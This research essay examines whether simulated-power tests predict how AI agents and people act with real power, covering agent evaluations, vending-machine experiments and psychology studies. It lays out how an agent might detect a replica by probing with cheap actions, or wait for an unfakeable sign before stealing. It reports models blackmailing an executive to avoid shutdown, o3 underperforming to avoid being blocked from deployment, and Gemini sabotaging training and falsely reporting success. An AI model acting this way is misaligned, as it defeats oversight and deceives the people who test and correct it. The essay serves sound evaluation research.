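In an updated account of ARC's research, a member of the organisation describes how it hopes to avoid the search. ARC would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to better estimate how the model behaves. Combined with a description of the inputs the model will meet, this estimate would give a probability of catastrophic failure without anyone having to see the model fail, and further training could reduce that probability. This is close to the job Hubinger gives the overseer, but the ARC member calls it a "hoped-for pipeline", so it is better evidence of what researchers are aiming for than of what they can do.

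### Would an agent wait for such a sign?

A sign has no effect on an agent that doesn't recognise it. The factors of RSA-2048 are just two long numbers to an agent that never thinks to multiply them. A language model would probably have to write out the multiplication or use a calculator program, which would leave a record that testers could see. Training can't have rewarded the model for responding to the factors, because they never appeared in training. Unless a developer or an attacker planted the response, the model would have to arrive at it through general reasoning, so the danger comes mainly from capable planners.

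Testers could fool a weaker agent with false factors. They can easily choose two numbers whose product matches RSA-2048 in roughly its first 150 and last 150 digits, which would satisfy an agent that checks only the ends. A tester who controls the agent's calculator could make it return RSA-2048 for any pair of numbers. Neither trick would work on an agent that does the whole multiplication itself. An agent convinced it is in a test may also make the opposite mistake and explain away a real sign, as some models with real access seem to have done in 2026.

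Most real opportunities to misuse power probably come with no proof that they are real. Carlsmith's employee has no such proof and may still decide to steal.

The prospect of proof later on can still make an agent wait, even if it would otherwise act now. Let r be the chance that, if the power is real, an unfakeable sign will appear while the agent can still use it. As before, p is the agent's credence that the power is real, G is its gain and L is its loss. Suppose that the agent can either act now or wait for the sign, and that it gives up if no sign comes. Waiting is worth p × r × G, because on a replica the sign never appears and the agent loses nothing. Acting now is better when:

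p > L / (L + (1 − r) × G)

With G at 100 and L at 50, the threshold is about 33% if no sign will ever come, 50% if r is 0.5, and about 83% if r is 0.9. An agent with a credence of 60% would act now if r were 0.5 and wait if r were 0.9. While the agent waits, a tester can't tell it from an honest one by its behavior.

An agent that waits may lose its opportunity. The company may change the password, or the manager who normally signs the transfers may come back from leave. If the agent expects to lose its access tonight, r is close to zero, and the agent has to decide on the evidence it already has.

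## How simulated and real power diverge over many steps

Two agents with the same belief state and the same policy act alike at that moment, but what each sees next depends on the system it is acting on. The live system shows what the bank and the suppliers actually did, while the replica shows whatever its engineers arranged. Once the agents have seen different things, their beliefs differ, and their actions may too. Williamson's two burglars likewise enter the house in the same way and act differently only after they have begun to search.

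### Three steps with a payment system

Take the agent that values a successful theft at 1 and getting caught on a replica at −9, so it moves the money only if its credence that the accounts are real is above 0.9. Engineers run one copy on the live payment system and one on a replica. Both start with a credence of 0.85.

First, both copies pay a supplier's invoice for $4,000. The screen shows that the payment has gone out and the balance has fallen. The engineers expected payments and reproduced this screen exactly, so neither copy learns anything from it, and both still have a credence of 0.85.

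Next, both copies write to the supplier to ask whether the money has arrived. Suppose that on the live system, a person reads the message and answers by the next morning 80% of the time. On the replica, a program has to write the answer, and it does so by then only 40% of the time. Say that the live copy gets an answer and the replica's copy doesn't. An answer is twice as likely on the live system, so the live copy's odds double and its credence that it is on the live system rises to 0.92. Silence is three times as likely on the replica, so the other copy's odds fall to a third and its credence drops to 0.65.

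At the third step, the live copy is above its threshold and transfers the whole balance to its own account, while the copy on the replica sends the supplier a reminder. From then on, the two copies face different problems, because the live copy has to hide a theft while the other is waiting for an email.

The single-moment claim holds throughout, since each copy does what the other would have done with the same credence. In 40% of runs the replica produces an answer in time, and the copy there steals too. But although the agent starts with the same belief on both systems, it steals at the third step in 80% of runs on the live system and 40% on the replica. The course-of-conduct claim is therefore false in general.

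### How large the difference can get

Suppose the replica is much better than this, so that after any given history, the distributions of the next observation on the two systems are at most 1% apart in total variation. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) states a standard fact that limits how far the two systems can then diverge: two random outcomes can always be paired so that they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between their distributions.

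So picture the two copies running side by side, with their luck matched as closely as the probabilities allow. As long as their histories are the same, their belief states are the same and they take the same action. Their next observations then differ at most one time in a hundred. The chance that their histories are still identical after 100 steps is at least 0.99^100, or about 37%. For anything the agent might do in that time, the probabilities on the two systems can therefore differ by at most:

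1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The limit depends on both the size of the difference and the length of the run:

| Largest difference at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |

These figures are upper limits, and the actual difference may be far smaller. For a case that reaches the 63% limit, suppose the replica shows a programmer's error message in 1% of steps and the live system never does. By step 100, an agent on the replica has a 63% chance of having seen the message. If seeing it once would stop a theft the agent would otherwise be certain to commit, the rates of theft differ by the full 63 points.

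Suppose instead that suppliers reply within an hour 51% of the time on the live system and 50% on the replica. This is also a difference of 1% at each step. But after 100 messages, the agent can expect 51 quick replies on the live system and 50 on the replica, and chance alone often shifts the count by five either way. The two sets of records are only about 8% apart.

Limits of this kind are familiar in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, where the basic result is the simulation lemma. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) designed an agent that builds its own model of an unfamiliar environment, and they needed to know how accurate that model had to be to predict the agent's reward. For a tester, the live system is the environment, the replica is the model, and the "reward" can be anything she wants to count,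 such as thefts. In their version of the lemma, when the reward is an average over T steps, the permitted error in the model's probabilities shrinks with the square of T, so predicting ten times as many steps requires probabilities that are a hundred times as accurate.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this is stricter than necessary. The usual proofs add a new error at every step, so the total can exceed 100%. An error of 1% at each of 100 steps already adds up to 100%, a limit that rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, which gives the 63%. By this method, keeping the total difference below 10% requires each step to be accurate to about 0.1% over 100 steps and 0.01% over 1,000. They also prove that this limit cannot be lowered, using a pair of systems much like the one with the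 error message. In one system, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever. In the other, each step has a small chance of moving it permanently into a worthless state.

Kearns and Singh assume that the agent can observe the true state of its environment, which an agent unsure of its accounts can't do. The side-by-side argument doesn't need this assumption, because it compares what the two copies have seen.

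Better mathematics won't reduce the limit any further, so the replica itself has to improve. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up the errors only along the path that the agent's policy takes, so the replica has to be accurate only in the places the agent visits. But a tester would have to know in advance where those are.

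### How quickly an agent finds out

The records from two systems may differ a good deal before an agent can tell which kind of system it is looking at. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed the standard way to study this. In his test, an observer choosing between two hypotheses keeps a running total of the evidence and stops once the total passes an upper or lower threshold. Each observation multiplies the odds that the power is real by some factor. The natural logarithm of that factor is the evidence from the observation, measured in nats, so adding up the evidence is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

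Suppose that suppliers answer on the same day 66% of the time on the live system and 50% on the replica. A same-day answer adds 0.28 nats to the total, and a later one subtracts 0.39. On the live system, the average message contributes 0.66 × 0.28 − 0.34 × 0.39, or about 0.05 nats. On the replica, the average is about −0.05. Lauritzen (2004) proves in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that, in general, the total is a random walk that drifts upward if one hypothesis is true and downward if the other is. If two copies of an agent, one on each system, start with the same credence and keep receiving such evidence and updating on it, their credences will therefore drift apart.

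Take an agent on the live system that starts out 99% sure it is in a test. To become 99% sure that its power is real, it has to go from odds of 1:99 to odds of 99:1, which takes 2 × ln 99, or 9.19 nats. Wald also showed that the average total of evidence equals the average evidence per step times the average number of steps, a result that Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, proves. At 0.05 nats per step:

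9.19 / 0.05 ≈ 184 steps

The last observation usually carries the total slightly past the threshold. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) gives the correction for this overshoot. Here a single answer can overshoot by at most 0.28 nats, which adds fewer than six steps. By Coad's formulas, an agent starting at even odds would need about 90 steps to become 99% sure one way or the other.

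An agent may act long before it is that sure. If its threshold is one third, its odds only have to rise from 1:99 to 1:2, which takes 3.9 nats, or about 78 steps. On the live system, it will eventually reach that threshold and steal. On the replica, misleading evidence would have to raise its odds by a factor of 49.5, and by a bound Coad derives, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1/49.5, or about 2%. Running the replica longer would hardly help the tester, because most of the evidence there pushes the agent away from theft.

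This assumes that the agent updates correctly, that the answers are independent, and that it knows how often suppliers answer on each kind of system. If the agent wrongly thought that real suppliers answered slowly, it would conclude from prompt answers on the live system that it was in a test.

The size of the difference at each step is also a poor guide to how soon an agent will notice it. If the suppliers reply within an hour 51% of the time in one case and 50% in the other, each message provides only 0.0002 nats of evidence on average, so moving the agent's odds from 1:99 to 99:1 would take about 46,000 messages. The programmer's error message is an equally small difference in total variation, but an agent that knows the live system never shows this message needs to see it only once to know it isn't in the live system.

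### Probing before committing

For a given kind of observation, Wald's test needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates. An agent can reduce the number further by choosing what to observe. Earlier, an agent sent a one-cent payment that a real bank would confirm at once nine times in ten and a replica five times in ten. On the live system, each such payment provides about 0.37 nats of evidence, so 25 payments, totaling 25 cents, provide as much as 184 messages to suppliers. The reduction would be smaller if the replica always handled these payments in the same way, since a second payment would then add little to the first.

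An agent that wants to misuse its power therefore has a reason to ask a few harmless questions before it does anything serious. It needs only one question that the replica answers badly, while the tester has to prepare for all of them. The tester also can't treat the questions as proof of bad intent, because a careful bookkeeper might send a small payment to check an account number before sending a large one.

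She might reduce the problem by restricting the agent to actions the replica handles well. To keep the comparison fair, she would have to restrict the agent in the same way on the live system, which would leave it with less power there.

### Where the differences come from

The tester has to supply a believable response to everything the agent does. If the agent has ten options at each step, there are a hundred possible courses of action after two steps and ten billion after ten. Nobody can write that many responses in advance, so, as with an invented archive, the tester has to make them up as the agent acts, without contradicting herself.

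Real people also have purposes of their own. A supplier who receives the same payment twice might return the money, keep quiet or send another invoice to see what happens. A bank might freeze the account, and an unpaid employee might call a newspaper. The tester can build any response she thinks of into the simulation, but real people also tell each other what worked and try new things.

These problems can reveal the replica to the agent, but its behavior there can diverge from what it would do on the live system even if it never doubts that its power is real. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents run vending machines, points out that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long after it makes them. Suppose an agent's investments grow by 5% a week on the live system, but the replica's designers guessed 4%. The agent would have a hundred times its starting sum after about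 95 weeks on the live system and about 118 on the replica. A test that ended after 100 simulated weeks would never show what the agent does with that much money. The money could also buy staff, or computing time for making better plans, and the tester would have to simulate those convincingly too.

Some steps can't be undone. If an agent on a replica wires the payroll abroad, engineers can restore the old balances and start again. On the live system, the staff go unpaid and the agent has to decide whether to confess, cover its tracks or take more. A tester who stops at the first theft doesn't find out which the agent would choose. Irreversible steps also preserve early differences. A missed sale may stop mattering once the shop restocks, but a closed account stays closed. Lobel and Parr's example reaches the ceiling because the agent can never leave the worthless state.

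Holding power may also change the agent. A new treasurer checks every payment twice, but after a quiet year she may approve them in batches and start to think of the money as hers to direct. Her policy has then changed, so a new recruit with the same beliefs about the accounts would not act the same way. A language model's learned parameters normally stay fixed while it works. Unless its developer retrains it on records of the job, its conduct can change only through what it reads, including its own notes and past messages.

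Time alone may be enough to produce such changes. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) describes Emergence World, a simulation in which groups of language models interact for weeks or months. Its developers say that the models committed crimes because they had time to develop distinct traits. This is their own interpretation of a simulated world, so it isn't evidence that real power has a special effect. If they are right, a tester could reproduce some of the changes by running a replica for long enough, but an afternoon-long test would miss them.

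### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has run much the same task in simulation and in reality. *Vending-Bench*, by the company's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent finds products with a search engine and orders them by email. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about the real companies.

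A formula simulates the customers. For each product, it starts from a usual price, a usual level of sales and a sensitivity to price. It then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety on offer, and adds random noise. Customers buy more or less as prices change, but they can't talk to the agent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. In its best run, the model kept track of its stock and noticed that sales rose at weekends. In its shortest run, it thought an order had already arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime.

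For the real version, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic set up a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who could send it messages.

One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which led others to order heavy metal objects too. Another offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Several talked the agent into giving them discount codes, and others used those discounts to argue down their own prices. The agent kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after someone pointed out that few people would pay for it when it was free from the staff fridge next to it.

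The agent's mistakes followed from these conversations. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost and sold them at a loss. It told the customer with $100 that it would keep the request in mind. It gave away goods, including a tungsten cube, and it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. The shop lost money. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. Customers in the simulation could not make requests, so the agent's dealings with them could not have revealed this weakness.

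The simulation came closer to predicting how the agent would break down. At the end of March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, and grew annoyed when a real employee said she didn't exist. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next day, it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. As in the simulated run that ended with messages to the FBI, a false belief led the agent to send the authorities increasingly alarmed messages.

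A second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent could now see what it had paid for each item and had instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting. A second AI agent acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, even though the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Loss-making weeks became rare.

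As the agent improved, its customers changed their methods. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were keen until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. In the confusion that followed, Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir was the real chief executive. Eventually the employees lost interest in tricking the shop, so Anthropic invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to try. After the first phase, a tester could have added haggling customers to the simulation, but she would probably not have thought of onion contracts.

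Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. The simulation now has a second edition that lasts a simulated year, and *AutoVend* also mentions an "Arena" in which several agents compete, each with its own machine. These agents can respond to one another, unlike the original formula for customers.

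The simulated shop and the real one differed in more than real power. They used different models and tools, and many of the real customers were deliberately trying to cause trouble. The real shop was also partly staged. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, the email tool couldn't send real emails, and the agent discovered that it was talking to people over Slack, not by email as its instructions had said. The agents may also have begun with different beliefs. In one run of Vending-Bench, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote repeatedly that it would "advance the simulation to the next day". These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of real power. The comparison is still good evidence that a simulation can miss an important part of an agent's conduct when it leaves out what customers might say.

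### Stubborn agents and short acts

An agent that doesn't revise its beliefs will diverge less. In the run that ended with the FBI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business dead and refused to continue for almost 700 messages, until the run stopped. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up in one run, but recovered more than 800 messages later, when it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. In some of the incidents of 2026, models with real access kept believing for hours that they were in a simulation.

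An agent that ignores evidence about whether its power is real will have the same credence that it is real after 100 steps on the simulated system as on the real one. Its behavior may still differ between the two because it responds to a different bank balance or a more persuasive customer, but evidence about whether its power is real won't add to the difference.

A short act gives the replica less time to diverge from the real system. If each observation differs by at most 1%, three steps can produce a difference of at most 3%. An agent that will steal with a single command as soon as it logs in sees only one screen that could reveal the replica. A plan that takes months, such as slowly making a company dependent on the agent's services, gives the agent thousands of chances to learn which system it is on.

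A tester can shorten a long task by copying the live system's records on day 50 and starting a replica from there. If the copied records convince the agent, ten more steps at 1% each can produce a difference of at most about 10%. But if a human clerk did the work for those 50 days, the records will show how the clerk used the power, and the agent might have left the company in a very different position by then.

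## Experiments on people given power that was not real

Psychologists ran simulated-power tests on people decades before anyone ran them on AI systems. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a student that he is in charge of some workers, or that the button in front of him delivers electric shocks, when in fact the workers don't exist or the button does nothing. The researchers then report how people use power. Their description is fair only if people use power they merely believe they have the same way they would use real power, and few of these studies set out to check that.

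### Managing workers who did not exist

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had 28 business students act as managers in a simulated company. According to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), half of them had formal powers, such as giving raises, docking pay and transferring workers, while the others could only use persuasion. All of them supervised from a distance, and the workers were fictitious.

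The students with formal powers relied on them, using persuasion in only 32 (16%) of their 198 attempts to influence their workers. The other managers used persuasion every time, but they had little else to use. The managers' opinions are more informative, because the design didn't bias them. Those with formal powers gave their workers lower ratings and tended to attribute the workers' efforts to things like pay. Managers without such powers were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker over a coffee or a Coke, only 35% of the managers with powers said yes, compared with 79% of the rest. With 14 managers in each group, that is 5 people against 11, and a gap that wide would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

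Kipnis changed what the students believed about their powers but never gave any of them real power. His results are evidence that believed power affects conduct. They don't show whether managers with the same beliefs and a real workforce would have behaved differently.

MacLellan could find no published replication, so he ran a small one with seven students. They sent emails to two invented subordinates who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles. Four of the students could raise a worker's pay by $2, threaten to cut it by $2 or fire the worker. Only two of the 28 attempts to influence the subordinates involved a threat of punishment, and MacLellan suggests that managers have become less willing to use power openly. But all four students with these powers offered a raise, so they were reluctant only to punish. Three of the seven also openly questioned whether the subordinates existed. People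 have little reason to threaten a worker they suspect isn't real, and the study is too small to show whether threats were rare because of that suspicion or because managers' behavior has changed.

### Doubt in Milgram's laboratory

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s gave people what looked like the power to kill. An experimenter instructed each participant to test another man's memory and to give him a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The man was working for Milgram, the shocks were fake, and in the best-known version his protests came from a tape recorder. About 65% of participants in that version continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

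Not all of Milgram's participants believed that the shocks were real. His assistant, Taketo Murata, compared participants' beliefs with the strength of the shocks they gave, in an unpublished study. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, people who fully believed that they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. If belief made no difference, this would happen in 18 or more variations only about 0.5% of the time. Perry, quoted on the website The Stream, says that people who believed the shocks were real were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

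Doubts on this scale would affect any forecast of what people would do with real shocks. Suppose that half the participants in the best-known version believed fully and that Perry's ratio applied to them. If 35% of all participants refused, then 50% of the believers and 20% of the others did. The forecast for people certain the shocks were real would be 50% obedience, compared with 65% for all participants.

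Participants who obeyed because they doubted the shocks resemble the agent that cares only about real harm, which behaves worse the more it suspects it is being tested. Refusing was awkward whether or not the shocks were real, so a participant had to weigh embarrassment that was certain against harm that was only possible.

Perry and colleagues compare people who fully believed the shocks were real with everyone else, which puts someone who was 90% sure in the same group as someone who was sure they were fake. The figures therefore can't show how confident people had to be that the shocks were real before they stopped.

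It is also unclear how far doubt caused obedience. Milgram asked about belief after the sessions, when people who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to say that they had never been fooled. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier study with the same problem. In recordings of 91 conversations from immediately after the experiments, most obedient participants said they had continued because they didn't think the man was really being harmed. They may have been telling the truth or looking for an excuse. Obedience may also have produced doubt during the session. The experimenter stayed calm while a man cried out in pain, which is good evidence of a hoax, and participants who kept going saw more of this than those who stopped early.

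Other researchers argue that participants' disbelief that the shocks were real can't easily explain how they behaved across Milgram's experiments and the many replications, and that it fits poorly with how they described the experience. Disbelief could still explain some of the obedience without explaining most of it.

### Mice that received no shocks

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, asked participants for something closer to a degree of belief. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No shock followed, whatever the student did. Another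 83 students only read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button.

Of the students facing the cages, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of those who read about the cages. People were therefore more willing to hurt the single mouse than the written answers suggested. Bostyn and colleagues also cite a study by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), who found that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical one.

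During the debriefing, only 12 of 198 students said they had been certain no shock would come. But on average the students reported being 55% certain of this, so their average credence that the shocks were real was about 0.45. Hindsight may have lowered that figure, since the students learned in the same debriefing that the mice were unharmed. Even so, many must have chosen while far from sure that the shocks were real. Yet Bostyn and colleagues found that taking scepticism into account did not change any of their results.

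The payoffs may explain why doubt mattered less here than it seems to have done for Milgram. Let p be a student's credence that the shock is real. The number of mice she can expect to suffer is:

- if she presses the button: p × 1
- if she leaves it alone: p × 5

A student who wants to spare more mice has reason to press as long as she thinks there is any chance the shock is real. A student who objects to hurting a mouse by her own action is in a similar position, because her objection also applies only if the shock is real. Doubt lowers the stakes of both choices equally, so it doesn't change which one each student prefers.

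The students had also judged ten similar written dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Their judgements predicted what the reading group said about the mice, but not what the other group did. Evans and Brandt pointed out that the difference between these two results was not statistically significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small to settle the matter.

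Other critics, Colman, Gold and Pulford, noted in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already compared real and hypothetical dilemmas, with some participants making choices that affected real donations of meals. They also objected to the use of deception. Bostyn and Roets took this to mean that the deception had made the students suspicious, and answered that suspicion depends on how believable a set-up is. They argued that the students would have been no less sceptical when they chose if the experimenters had really shocked the mice when the timer ran out.

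That reply applies the single-moment claim, but the experiment didn't test the claim, because no mouse received a shock. It compared people who thought a shock was possible with people who knew it was imaginary. The two groups also had different tasks, since one had 20 seconds to press a button and the other answered a question.

### Real control over other people's money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, used no deception. They appointed some students as leaders, who decided how to divide real money between themselves and their followers. The followers were students in the same experiment and had no say.

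In one study, 162 leaders each made a single choice. All of them could choose a selfish option, in which the followers lost six units in total for every five the leader gained. The estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39% for leaders with one follower and three options, 61% for those with three followers and three options, and 59% for those with one follower and a fourth, even more selfish option. It was 78% for leaders with three followers and all four options.

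A second study followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds, in three blocks of five. Before the game, the participants voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. Every leader then began with one follower and three options. For 72 of them, the researchers added two followers at the start of the second block and a more selfish option at the start of the third. The other 96 kept the same power throughout. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a block was:

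| | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders whose power grew | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Leaders whose power stayed the same | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Leaders became more selfish over repeated rounds when they were given more power, but holding the same power for 15 rounds had no clear effect. Leaders who scored higher on honesty in a personality test made fewer selfish choices at first, but they too became more selfish when given more power. A tester who watched only the first five rounds would have underestimated how selfish these leaders later became.

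This is weaker evidence that power changes the person who holds it. With one follower, the selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points and took 60 from the follower. With three followers, the leader gained the same 50 points but each follower lost only 20, so a leader might have felt he was doing less harm to any one of them. The new option in the last block gave the leader 150 extra points, three times as many, and someone whose character hadn't changed might have taken it for that reason. All 15 rounds also took place in one session, so they don't measure any effect of a year in charge.

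### Feeling powerful and having power

Having power doesn't guarantee that a person feels powerful. Anderson, John and Keltner (2012) defined the sense of power as how a person perceives their ability to influence others. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, says that some people tend to feel powerful whatever their position, and cites research on people in powerful positions who feel powerless. People can also feel powerful without holding a position of power. *It's All About Power*, which tests a German version of Anderson and colleagues' questionnaire, gives the example of an employee who makes the decisions in a negotiation without formal authority.

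Tost therefore questions the assumption in many reviews of laboratory research that holding power reliably makes people feel powerful. She reports that in an experiment she ran with Johnson, giving people control over resources could affect their behaviour differently from making them feel powerful.

The sense of power is vaguer than believed power. A manager may feel powerful all day without having any view on whether she can approve a particular transfer. Tost separates this conscious feeling from a network of learned associations that links power with confidence and action. The network can operate without a person noticing, and an expansive posture may activate it in someone who controls nothing. If so, the trappings of a real office might change what people do without changing their beliefs about their power. The evidence is mixed. Tost notes that researchers have failed to reproduce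 some of the best-known findings about such unconscious cues, including one in which words associated with old age made people walk more slowly.

She also suspects that common laboratory methods have hidden a link between power and responsibility. She suggests that people who hold power and feel it may become more attentive to others. MacLellan describes an experiment by Overbeck and Park (2001) that is consistent with this. Participants exchanged emails in the role of a professor or a student, and those playing the professor remembered more details.

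Other studies find that feeling powerful makes people worse. University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes research by Nicole Mead and colleagues, who told half of 206 people that they would be the boss in a group task. The promise alone made them feel more entitled. Foulk and his colleagues studied employees at work and made them feel more powerful on some days. On those days, the employees reported treating their co-workers more abusively and thought that others had been ruder to them. Their formal positions had not changed, so the difference came from how powerful they felt, but the study relied on their own accounts of their behaviour.

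### The comparison these experiments leave out

In separate experiments by Kipnis, Milgram and Bostyn's team, people differed in what they believed about their power, but nobody had the power in question. Bendahan and colleagues changed belief and actual power together, and Foulk's team changed how powerful people felt while their jobs stayed the same. None of these experiments changed actual power while holding belief fixed.

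A small change to Bendahan and colleagues' game would test whether leaders' belief that they have power settles how they choose. Half of the leaders would divide money among real followers, and the other half would see the same screens but have no followers. After choosing, and before learning anything more, each leader would estimate the probability that the followers existed. If belief settles the choice, leaders who gave the same probability should choose selfishly equally often in both halves. The study would need nearly 400 leaders in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% versus 60% choosing selfishly. Bendahan and colleagues' longer study had 168 leaders.

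The result of a single private choice is hardly in doubt, because the followers receive their money only afterwards. The experiment would be more informative if it lasted for weeks and the followers could complain, bargain or leave.

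## Language models that take a scene for real or for a test

Researchers can run the same scene on a language model hundreds of times from an identical start, train the model to accept a falsehood, or alter its internal activity while it works, none of which psychologists can do with a student. Most of their scenes are simulated-power tests, in which the model controls an inbox or a research project that doesn't exist. These tests can show whether the model's belief about its power affects what it does, and how well testers can control that belief. They can't show whether real power matters once belief is fixed, because the model never has real power in them.

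### Sorting runs by what the model says

In the easiest method, researchers run a scene many times without trying to change the model's belief about it, then sort the runs by whether the model's output described the scene as real or as a test.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) introduced a blackmail scene that several later teams have reused. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a version in which the model is Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Emails in Alex's inbox show that an executive called Kyle will shut it down at 5pm and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 reportedly resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it said the scene was real, and in about 6.5% of the runs in which it said the scene was a test.

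It is tempting to conclude that the model behaved better because it thought it was in a test. But nobody assigned the runs to the two groups, and whatever led the model to call the scene a test might also have kept it from blackmail. Suppose that in half of 2,000 runs the model happens to read the inbox carefully, and in the other half hastily. Careful reading makes it both more likely to notice that the scene is staged and less likely to blackmail anyone. Its belief has no effect at all:

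| | Says the scene is real | Says it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Careful runs | 100, of which 5 blackmail | 900, of which 45 blackmail |
| Hasty runs | 950, of which 570 blackmail | 50, of which 30 blackmail |
| All runs | 1,050, of which 575 blackmail (55%) | 950, of which 75 blackmail (8%) |

The overall gap is almost as large as the reported one, even though careful runs lead to blackmail 5% of the time and hasty runs 60% of the time, whatever the model writes about whether the scene is real. Comparing careful runs only with careful runs, and hasty runs only with hasty ones, removes the gap, as it did for the trusting and wary people in the earlier example. But a tester first has to know that care matters.

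A model's incentives can also affect how much it talks about tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the reasoning that the company's o3 model wrote at different stages of its training. In one version of a scene, the model read that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. In another, a score below that level would block it. As training went on, the model's talk of evaluation rose significantly only in the first version, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Such an incentive could lead a model both to mention evaluation and to misbehave.

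OpenAI reports that remarks by o3 such as "This looks like a test of alignment" causally influenced how often it misbehaved. But sorting transcripts by whether they contain such remarks can't by itself show how large that influence is, or even its direction.

In some scenes the gap nearly disappears. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on a fictional research project. The team was about to train a model to remove some of its capacity for introspection. Gemini had objected, and the project lead had overruled it. In one run, Gemini planted a file of zeros where the training program would look for its data, so the program ran normally but removed nothing. Gemini then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

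Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs: 7 of the 12 in which it said the scene might be a test (58%) and 4 of the 8 in which it did not (50%). With so few runs, chance could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points in either direction, so the 8-point difference is weak evidence that suspicion affected its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues note that, of the models they tested, Gemini voiced suspicion most often and accounted for all but one of the covert interventions. They can't rule out that it recognised the scene as a test even when it didn't say so.

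It can also be hard to classify a run as one that the model took for real or for a test. In a transcript published by OpenAI, a model fills in a survey that will help to decide what powers a future copy of it receives. It picks answers that it expects to bring more autonomy and control. A review board that can't see those answers then asks the model to send them, and warns that it will deny all upgrades if the model seems too eager for power. The model wonders whether the exercise is about misalignment, then sends the board a different, modest set of answers. It calls the conversation "obviously a disguised test of deception" only when the board asks it to confirm that the two sets match. Classifying the whole run as a recognized test would hide the fact that the model deceived the board while it was only suspicious.

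### Telling a model what to believe

Researchers can avoid the sorting problem by choosing at random which runs include a statement that the scene is real. The easiest place to put the statement is the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. But the model may treat the statement as part of a role and act as a character who believes the accounts are real, while its operative belief is that they are not.

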